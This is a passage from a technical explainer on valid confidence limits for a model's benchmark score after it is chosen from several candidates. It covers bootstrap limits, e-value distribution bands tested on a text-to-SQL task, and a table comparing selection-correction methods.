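3. Find the level that 95 percent of these highest percentiles stay below. This is the confidence level each model needs. For identical models it is 95 percent, and for 20 independent models it is about 99.7 percent.
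4. Give more weight to items that the chosen model failed, until a score as high as the observed one would be just rare enough at that level. The weighted score is the lower limit.

When models are similar, correcting for selection can lower the confidence limit very little. Rink and Brannath tested a shortlist of six models on 175 breast cancer cases, and each model classified 96.0 percent correctly. Their corrected lower limit was 92.8 percent, only 0.1 percentage points below the limit for a single preselected model with the same basic bootstrap method. A standard correction that ignores the similarity between models gave 91.3 percent.

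In simulations with 50 to 150 evaluation cases, the method had the most reliable coverage of those compared, and evaluating several models led to slightly better final models. Both advantages shrank as the samples grew. *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance* (Rink, 2025) proves that a later version's coverage approaches the stated level in large samples, however the final model is chosen from those evaluated, even informally. The method can't handle a model that passes every item, because reweighting identical results changes nothing. In that case, Rink and Brannath suggest an exact interval.

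### E-values and the text-to-SQL test

*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents a method for teams that want to know more than a model's average performance, such as how often its responses take longer than two seconds. The method puts a band around the whole distribution of a performance measure for each shortlisted model. It controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of shortlisted models whose band misses the true distribution somewhere.

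The method uses e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence against a hypothesis. When the hypothesis is true, an e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so large values are rare. Suppose the team shortlists M of K models and wants a false coverage rate of at most δ. A model's band then misses only if the e-value for its true distribution is at least K/(δM), so the number of misses for that model, 0 or 1, is at most δM/K times that e-value. Averaging over the M shortlisted models cancels M, so the fraction of bands that miss is at most δ/K times the sum of all K e-values. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected fraction is at most δ. This argument doesn't depend on how the models were selected, so the team can use any selection rule.

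With m reporting items, a split gives each band a margin of

√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

The e-value method uses all n items but requires stronger evidence:

√( ln(2/p*) / (2n) )

Here p* is a stricter error level than δ, and it gets stricter as the shortlist becomes a smaller part of the candidates.

The paper's language model experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turn questions into SQL queries. The researchers compared 43 ways of generating an answer, such as taking the best of several attempts or revising a draft, and kept the 30 with the lowest average loss on 50 examples. The e-value method consistently gave better performance guarantees than splitting, but the splits left only 20 to 40 percent of the examples for reporting. For these 43 configurations and a shortlist of 30, at the paper's target rate of 10 percent, the formulas give narrower bands than a split only when the split leaves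 less than about half of the examples for reporting. An even split would have given bands of almost exactly the same width. In a test on mobile network data, some splits did better than the e-value method when data was plentiful and the reliability target was less strict.

The method suits long shortlists better than single winners. With 43 candidates and the same target, its bands are narrower than Bonferroni's only if the team keeps about 17 or more. For one winner out of 20 on 1,000 items, its 95 percent margin is 7.0 points, partly because the band must hold for any distribution, and a team that reports one pass rate has no reason to accept a margin that wide.

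### Comparing the methods

Unless the table states otherwise, the margins below are for one winner among 20 equally good candidates with independent errors and a pass rate of 70 percent on 1,000 items. "Unrecorded choice" means the team picked a candidate informally and did not record why.

| Method | What the team must know | Coverage | 95 percent margin | After an unrecorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
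| Even split | Nothing about the selection | Conditional | 4.0 points | Valid |
| Bonferroni | Number of candidates | Simultaneous | 4.4 points | Valid if the count includes every candidate |
| Bootstrap limits | Every evaluated model's result on each item | Simultaneous, in large samples | About 4.4 points for a two-sided version, or 3.6 at a correlation of 0.9 | Valid for any choice among the evaluated models |
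| Truncated normal | Selection rule, scores and correlations | Conditional | From 2.8 points to no limit on the lower side | Invalid |
| Hybrid | Selection rule, scores and correlations | Unconditional | 2.9 to 5.3 points on the lower side | Invalid |
| Locally simultaneous | Selection rule and all scores | Unconditional | 2.9 to 4.4 points | Invalid |
| Zoom correction | All candidates and their scores | Simultaneous | Below Bonferroni for the top scorer | Valid for any listed candidate, but wider for low scorers |
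| Lottery | Selection probabilities, scores and correlations | Conditional | Depends on the randomness | Invalid if the team overrides the draw |
| Carving | Rule used on the selection split | Conditional | 2.8 to 4.0 points | Invalid |
| Thinning, half for selection | Standard errors and correlations | Conditional | 4.0 points | Valid if the choice used only the selection part |
| Fission, 20 percent flipped | How the candidates' results are related | Conditional | About 3.4 points | Valid if the choice used only the noisy results |
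| E-value bands | Number of candidates | Average over the shortlist | 7.0 points | Valid if the count includes every candidate |
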